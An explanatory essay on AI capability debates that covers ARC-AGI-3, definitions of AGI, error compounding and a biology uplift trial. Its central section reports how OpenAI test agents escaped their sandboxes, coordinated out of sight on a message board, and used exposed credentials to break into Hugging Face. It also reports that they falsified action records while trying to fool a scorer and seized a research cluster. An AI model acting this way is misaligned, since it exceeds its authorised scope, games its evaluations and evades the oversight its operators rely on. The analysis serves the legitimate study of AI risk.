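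Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about networks of points and lines. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step of an argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) lists a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

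Independent checking of these results varies widely. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself, on games it had not published. Anyone can rerun a Lean proof without trusting OpenAI, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Referees often take months to review a single paper, so it will be a long time before anyone knows how many of the 722 are both correct and interesting.

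If even a few of them are, the model did more than repeat its training data, which did not contain the proofs. It may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too.

### Three sceptical explanations

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that companies trained their models on puzzles much like those in the test. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles and solve them, check the answers with software, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles will probably resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's colours for those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

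This shows that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material, much of which has been public since 2019, but not how much of the score came from practice. For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so practice should help less. But companies had almost six months between the launch and Astra's result to build similar games, and only they know whether they did.

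Targeted practice matters a great deal on Chollet's definition, because a system that needed a million puzzles has not learned efficiently. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly questions whether a model that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases. An employer or a criminal cares less about how the model got its skill, as long as the model can do the job.

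Another explanation is that models improve fastest where software can check their answers. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, today's reasoning models can automate a subject when the underlying model knows enough about it and training can give exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Programming, mathematics and puzzles meet both conditions. This explanation fits the evidence well, and it gives reason to expect slower progress in work such as counselling or diplomacy, where software cannot score the answers. It gives less reason to expect slow progress in computer crime, because software can check whether an attempt to break into a server worked.

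The third explanation is cost. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the model was about 37 times as expensive as a person. But the 99.9% run was cheaper, at about $342 a game, and Faisal reports that all the winning contest entries can run offline, without a large company's servers. Cost limits who can use an ability at a given time, but it can fall quickly.

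The contest teams designed their systems for ARC, so a score of 91.25% is stronger evidence of targeted training than of general intelligence. The result does show that solving such puzzles doesn't require an enormous model.

### Whether general intelligence has arrived

A commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Its definition requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in each. The definition uses undisputed examples of general intelligence to set how much is sufficient.

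The commentary mainly argues that we should judge LLMs by the same standard as people. We consider other people generally intelligent because of what they say and do, without seeing inside their minds, and we don't require them to be perfect or to excel at everything. LLMs show more breadth than any one person, and the commentary concludes that they meet this standard for general intelligence.

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities at Cambridge, replies that this standard works for people only because nobody built them to pass it. Engineers design LLMs to produce language that looks thoughtful, so treating that appearance as evidence of thought is circular. He would rather say that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, and then ask whether that is good enough for the task. It often is for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it may not be for consoling a lonely person,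 because the words might need to come from someone.

The charge of circularity is strong against tests in which a system only has to convince somebody, such as the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. It is weak against ARC-AGI-3 and Lean proofs, because a model cannot finish a level by seeming to understand the game, and Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it sounds. Salvaggio's description of LLMs as shuffling language also fits poorly with the experiments in which editing an internal representation changed a model's behaviour. But his practical advice doesn't depend on that description, and a hospital would benefit from following it whether or not AGI has arrived.

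A month after the *Nature* commentary appeared, every leading model scored 0.50% or less on games that members of the public could learn in minutes. That looked like a serious gap in breadth, although OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness caused part of it. Most of the gap had closed by September, but ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

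ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. Its definition is also more demanding than the commentary's, because it requires an AGI to be able to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person. A system that lacks even one such skill fails this definition but could still meet the commentary's, which allows many gaps. The two sides can therefore agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

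### What people predicted

*Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, collects several forecasts that AI would soon take over human work. Sceptics have made forecasts too, and both groups have a mixed record.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
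| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within five years, so training them should stop | Hospitals are short of radiologists in 2026 |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Simple sums probably beyond a pure language model | GPT-3 did such sums within months |
| LeCun and Browning, 2022 | A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Hard to test, since leading models now learn from more than language |
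| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | Models might do everything software engineers do in 6 to 12 months | The period ends in January 2027 |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI likely to need far more actions than people to learn new games | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels, with the adapter |

These examples are not a fair sample, since Mitchell chose them to show that forecasts fail. Still, the sceptics in the table were most clearly wrong about particular tests, and the enthusiasts about whole occupations. Mitchell explains this by saying that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. A radiologist also has to see how the tasks relate to each other and adapt to unexpected events, which benchmarks rarely measure.

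Arguments for light regulation that rest on models failing a particular test are therefore likely to become outdated, as happened with ARC-AGI-3 after about six months. Calling for emergency measures because a model has passed a test requires further evidence that the ability carries over to the real world.

### Why one system can be both brilliant and inept

Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for performing excellently on some problems while failing surprisingly on similar ones. In people, having one skill is a fair sign of having related ones. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly solve the arithmetic problem about Oliver's kiwis, but some models in Apple's tests solved harder problems and got that one wrong. Even Ilya Sutskever, who thinks that predicting text leads to real understanding, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

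AI systems sometimes appear more capable than they are. Mitchell describes a network that was very good at recognising cancerous skin lesions in photographs, partly because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside the dangerous ones. Without the rulers, the network is less accurate.

In other cases the model has a real ability that covers less than people assume. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an experiment by Mitchell and Martha Lewis, who gave GPT models letter puzzles. For example, if abcd becomes abce, what does qrst become? The usual answer is qrsu, because u follows t. The researchers then gave an alphabet with b and u swapped, so the right answer was qrsb. People still did well, but every GPT model tested got worse. The models could apply the rule to the alphabet they knew from training. These models date from early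 2024 or before, and the result is weak evidence about Astra, but it shows that a model can have a real ability and still fail on an easy variant of the same puzzle.

People find the altered alphabet only slightly harder because they judge difficulty by how much thinking a problem requires. For a model, difficulty also depends on how different the problem is from its training. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore objects to the word "jagged", which makes the pattern of strengths and weaknesses sound random. It argues that models are strong where developers had data and a way to check answers. If that is right, people could predict many of the weaknesses, provided developers disclosed what they had trained the models on.

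Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it is a mistake to place all minds on one scale, with machines below, level with or above people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and goals and environments come in countless kinds. Any overall score depends on how much weight each kind gets, and no set of weights is the correct one.

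Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on both programming and reading everyday scenes, and a model scores 95 on programming and 20 on scenes. If the two count equally, the model averages 57.5 and the person is ahead. If programming counts for 60% of the total, the model scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65 and overtakes the person, though its abilities have not changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this makes them stupid. Success on a single kind of test does not show broad ability either. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us.

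Their argument is persuasive about single mistakes, but many failures of the same kind, such as a model repeatedly including irrelevant numbers, are good evidence of a weakness in that area. The strangeness of a mistake also matters for safety. A hospital can plan for a tired doctor's mistakes because it has seen them before, but it has much less experience with a machine that gives excellent advice all morning and then misses something obvious.

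For the same reason, "limited" and "powerful" are poor categories for a law. A rule that took effect once AI became generally intelligent would already apply under the *Nature* commentary's definition but not yet under ARC Prize's. A rule about a specific ability, such as breaking into a company's network, gives inspectors something to test. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, with the tools and memory its users will have, because changing only the harness raised Astra's score on the same games from 62.7% to 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting.

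## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Developers already test specific abilities such as breaking into a network. In July 2026 OpenAI was running one such test, called ExploitGym, when hundreds of the AI agents taking it, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who agree on most of the facts have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

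### What happened

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

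In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the trouble to May. Agents in training, each supposedly working alone, discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service in the same way, and they decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the volume of agent activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

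The next day an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave notes and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them investigate at its offices for six days.

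On 10 July one agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. From 11 July agents used them to get into the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained credentials for other internal systems. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. By then some agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

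The direct harm was modest. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, later said the intruders stole no critical data, as ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports. But a criminal with the same credentials could have done much more harm.

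### What the agents were trying to achieve

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the ExploitGym test. The company thinks the agents guessed that it might host the test's solutions and went to get them. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they already had the answers. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that a scoring program would check their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. In many tasks that flaw did not lead to the flag, so the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, including falsifying the record of their own actions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to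 find out how the scorer worked.

This finding rests on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model sorted them by motive, labeling 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or past attempts for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since both involve looking for a way to pass the test without doing the task.

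The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

### LeCun's reading and two others

Yann LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, blames the engineering. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

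The evidence on containment supports him. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running the software on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

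LeCun's claim about what OpenAI asked for is weaker. OpenAI instructed each agent to attack one program through one specified flaw. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged going beyond these instructions, and found no agent that considered the attack on Hugging Face part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

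He has a better case if "asked" includes what training rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training algorithm rewarded the result. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. So OpenAI had partly taught its agents to behave like this, without meaning to. That is hardly reassuring, because people who worry about loss of control have long warned that developers may reward something other than what they want.

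OpenAI's reading is closer to theirs. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' behaviour towards one another supports this, since it shows that their goals had drifted far from the tasks OpenAI had set. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

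However, Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A few agents refused to join. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

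In Random Length News, media scholar Nolan Higdon calls the agents "unintelligent and unable to follow basic instructions". He thinks the danger comes from people who put such systems in charge of important decisions because they believe them to be intelligent. An opinion article in TechCentral.ie similarly describes the agents' reasoning as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games. Both writers share LeCun's low opinion of the systems, but unlike him they are concerned and want AI regulated.

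Higdon could point to hundreds of agents that spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Agents also made confident but wrong predictions about when their virtual computers would restart. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, one decided the server was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. But an agent that writes down exactly what its instructions allow and then does something else has understood the instructions well enough to state them.

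### Evidence that could separate the readings

A stronger sandbox would have prevented the break-in on any of these accounts, so that fact doesn't help decide between them. Whether agents try to get out of a sandbox that holds is better evidence. In May, an agent in training needed files it couldn't reach for a spreadsheet task, and it tried to force its way onto the internet through the software service. The sandbox held, so bad containment cannot explain why the agent tried.

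The difficulty of the tasks also helps. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones therefore came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The agents seem to have broken the rules mostly when they had no permitted way to pass. If they simply could not follow instructions, they should have broken the rules on easy tasks too. Time may explain part of the difference, because agents finish easy tasks sooner, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason.

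OpenAI also repeated the test with the standing instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This counts against Higdon, since the agents evidently responded to instructions, and it gives LeCun some support, since ordinary precautions made a large difference. But these are OpenAI's own early results. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven of the 700 agents, when only one was needed to find the credentials, and a small remaining tendency can still matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

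A further experiment would give agents an impossible task and let them report it as broken without losing marks. If nearly all of them did so, the design of the test would explain most of what happened in July. If many still looked for ways to cheat, it would be harder to blame the test. The research model itself would be the ideal subject, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and the outside investigators could not question it. Newer models will be less useful as evidence about July, because OpenAI is now training them to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

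Models can misdescribe their own thinking, and the evidence about the agents' reasoning has other weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the agents' point of view. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although the investigators saw only small and obvious tests. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study and could remove confidential details from their report.

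Even so, the evidence about the agents' actions is good enough to draw conclusions. LeCun is largely right about how the agents got out, but OpenAI gives a better explanation of why they tried. Higdon is right that they showed poor judgement, but he underestimates what they could do.

### What an agent needs to do serious harm

Harm by an agent acting against its operators' wishes depends on five conditions. Most of them have little to do with understanding.

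| Condition | In July 2026 | Does the agent need understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at each step | Agents found and combined previously unknown flaws | Yes, on the ability-based account, but only of computer systems |
| Persistence | Many agents ran for days and rarely gave up | Very little, since a computer virus also keeps trying |
| Access | A shared service led to the internet, where people had exposed credentials | No |
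| A wrong goal or instruction | Training had rewarded cheating, and agents took up one another's goals | No |
| Failed safeguards | OpenAI had turned off filters, and staff missed warnings | No, though getting past a safeguard takes skill |

Hacking skill requires understanding, because an agent can't memorise how to exploit a flaw that nobody has found. The agent has to cope with new cases, as the ability-based account requires. It probably also has some internal representation of the network it is moving through, as the model-based account requires, though nobody has published an examination of these agents' internal workings. The agents got into the servers, and it made no difference to Hugging Face whether their words had the right causal connection to the world or whether they were conscious.

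A wrong goal requires no understanding, though this is less obvious. Harm requires only that a system's actions keep moving towards a particular result, and training can produce that whether or not the system wants anything. This holds even if the agents had no goals at all, as Lin, who distinguishes competence at tasks from having desires and intentions, might argue. A person can also supply the harmful goal, as when someone misuses AI to make biological weapons.

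Serious harm requires all five conditions, so people can prevent it by removing any one of them. This is the best argument for LeCun's confidence, since companies can restrict access and improve safeguards without settling whether their models understand anything. But the conditions aren't independent, because a more skilful agent can find access that its operators didn't know about. The agents in this case reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software service. Safeguards that stop one model may therefore fail to stop a more skilful one.

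### Whether errors add up

LeCun has another reason to doubt that AI agents can carry out long and dangerous operations. He has argued since 2023 that an LLM's errors compound as its output gets longer. If it has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

A system with a 1% error rate per step completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If agents worked this way, a long cyberattack would almost always fail.

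The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Its results include 3 full completions in 10 attempts and, in another set, 6 in 10. LeCun's formula gives the success rate per step that each result would imply:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963 and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984.

So a gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate. The difference grows with the length of the task:

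| Success per step | Completes 32 steps | Completes 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 30% | 2.3% | about 18 steps |
| 98.4% | 60% | 20% | about 43 steps |
| 99.5% | 85% | 61% | about 138 steps |

An improvement from 96.3% to 98.4% would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes success on a 100-step task almost nine times as likely. The formula LeCun uses to argue that long tasks are hopeless also shows how quickly they can become feasible. However, the institute's two results are not firm evidence of such an improvement, because with only ten attempts in each set, two equally capable systems could easily differ by this much through luck.

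The formula's main flaw is its assumption that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong. If it could never recover, it would complete a 32-step task only 3.4% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, 1% of its steps fail for good, and it completes the task 0.99³² ≈ 72% of the time. The 96.3% and 98.4% figures therefore describe how often a system eventually gets through a step, and its first attempts may fail much more often.

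The agents in July made many mistakes. They set off false alarms and had to apologise to the others, one accidentally impersonated another, and several seem to have crashed their own virtual computers. Mistakes like these rarely stopped the group, because other agents carried on and some left notes for their successors. Numbers also helped. If each of 700 agents had only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a system, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

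1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

That agent could then tell the rest. The true figure may well be lower, because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things.

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it finds out about it. The agents could see at once when a command failed on a server, but they got no such feedback about the scorer, because each run ended when the agent submitted its answer. They held their false belief for days, and much of their later work depended on it. LeCun's argument is therefore weak for cyberattacks. It is stronger for work in which mistakes come to light only after months, such as running a company, and an attempt to take power from people would probably involve a lot of work of that kind.

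### What the incident shows about loss of control

Hundreds of agents clearly acted against their operators' intent over several days. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and from other companies' systems, and it failed at both.

People could stop the agents once they noticed what was happening. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining test runs on 19 July. Neither company appears to have met organised resistance. Some agents had agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, which fits poorly with the fear that such systems will try to survive at any cost. But OpenAI took 11 days from the first message on the new board to realise that something was seriously wrong, and during that time its ability to switch the agents off was of little use to Hugging Face.

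No mass harm resulted, partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, and destroying Hugging Face's servers would not have helped. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete running servers, but decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risk. Agents with a different goal could have used the same access to cause much more damage, so the small harm is weak evidence that agents lack the ability to do worse. The incident also does not show how agents would get from access to a company's servers to killing large numbers of people, which would require some way of affecting the physical world.

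Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, still puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero". As Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out, this is his personal estimate, and an incident like the break-in cannot show how likely future catastrophes are. It also does not prove that the probability is high. The break-in does refute the narrower claim that systems whose understanding is in dispute cannot act effectively against their operators' wishes.

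The incident also shows that the risk can begin before a model is released. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack.

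## A laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents did harm that nobody had asked for. Catastrophe could also come from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Developers and governments worry particularly about biological weapons, since a contagious disease can kill people whom the attacker could never have reached. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, so for now the concern is that people will use AI to help them make such weapons.

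When a person is in charge, the model's understanding matters less than uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the model than with the tools they had before, such as a search engine.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, suggests first asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI will give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the skill they lack.

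Suppose N people want to carry out such an attack, and each has a probability p of succeeding without AI. If AI multiplies that probability by u, the expected number of successful attacks is N × p × u. A fivefold uplift adds little danger if p is one in a billion, but a great deal if p is one in a thousand. AI might also increase N by tempting people who would otherwise not have tried.

### What the trial found

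Nobody can measure p or u for real attackers, but researchers can measure how much AI helps ordinary people with similar laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

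Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core tasks. This difference is too small to show that either group did better, since two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead.

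Some results suggested that the models helped. In a task that involved growing human cells, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate. The models may therefore have helped people to start and make progress more than to finish.

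### What the uplift estimate allows and excludes

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that LLM access made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

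The interval is consistent with LLMs having reduced success by about a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled it. Under the statistical model, the probability of some improvement is 85.5%. The interval makes a fivefold or tenfold increase very unlikely, at least for people like these using models from 2025.

For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, adding LLMs would give

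6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%,

with a range from 4.5% to 15.5%. For every 100 such novices, that is anywhere from two fewer successes to nine more.

The trial therefore does not show that AI was no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that, by their calculation, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

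### How the result changed experts' estimates

The result still surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters taken before the results were known. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

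| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 5% without.

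So the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to accompany only a rough doubling of the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles besides laboratory work. Even so, if such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise in risk from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths in a single year. But these are guesses about an event with hardly any precedents, and the forecasters had just been wrong about something much easier to predict.

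### Whether hands-on skill is the barrier

Sceptics can take the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone who already does it. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so a model that makes them easier to find may not remove the main obstacle. LeCun and Browning similarly argue that language leaves out much of what people know. Participants in both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single LLM.

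Some results don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells was supposed to require a lot of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. People did much worse at a task that involved assembling DNA, even though part of it was planning they could do on a computer. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, the models should have got the planning right.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the LLM group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials for this task as choosing correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong options, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

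The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12/29, or about 41%, rather than the 12/56, or 21%, that the original count implied. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a faulty plan and 17 had a sound one. The people who planned well may also have had better manual skills, so correcting everyone else's plan might not have raised their success rate to 41%. Still, bad advice was evidently a large part of the problem, and developers can improve advice more easily than they can improve a user's manual skills.

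Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports their argument for growing cells but not for the whole sequence, which more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete.

### Old models, a small sample and inexperienced users

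People who think the risk is high can reply that the trial provides little evidence about today's models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests have stopped being informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real-world risk.

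The participants may also have failed to get the best out of their models. On a test of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, leading experts scored an average of 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with LLMs scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently missed much of what the models could offer, as did the doctors who used GPT-4 to help diagnose patients. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, though participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

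The trial does not show how much AI would help more experienced people, who could spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or teams of them. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that make a real attack harder, but a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documents, covers the company's uplift trial with Claude Mythos Preview, but that trial scored written protocols, so it did not test the part that sceptics consider hard. The forecasters expected only 7% of the LLM group to succeed if the laboratory trial were repeated in 2026. Their estimates for the first trial were too high, so the only strong reason to think this one is too low is that they made it before anyone had shown how many failures came from bad advice.

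### How developers rate their own models

Developers had to make decisions before any of this evidence existed. In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat its new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could, and called the rating precautionary. Because of the rating, OpenAI added safeguards, including refusals and a system that passes suspicious requests to experts. One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought launching without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

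Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 earlier that year because it could not rule out uplift. It now uses two thresholds. *CB Threat Models* defines the lower one, CB-1, as significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

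The higher rating is harder to judge. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also placed that model below CB-2, but acknowledged that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it previously referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording is more specific, but a model could plainly help a team a great deal without replacing the best specialists.

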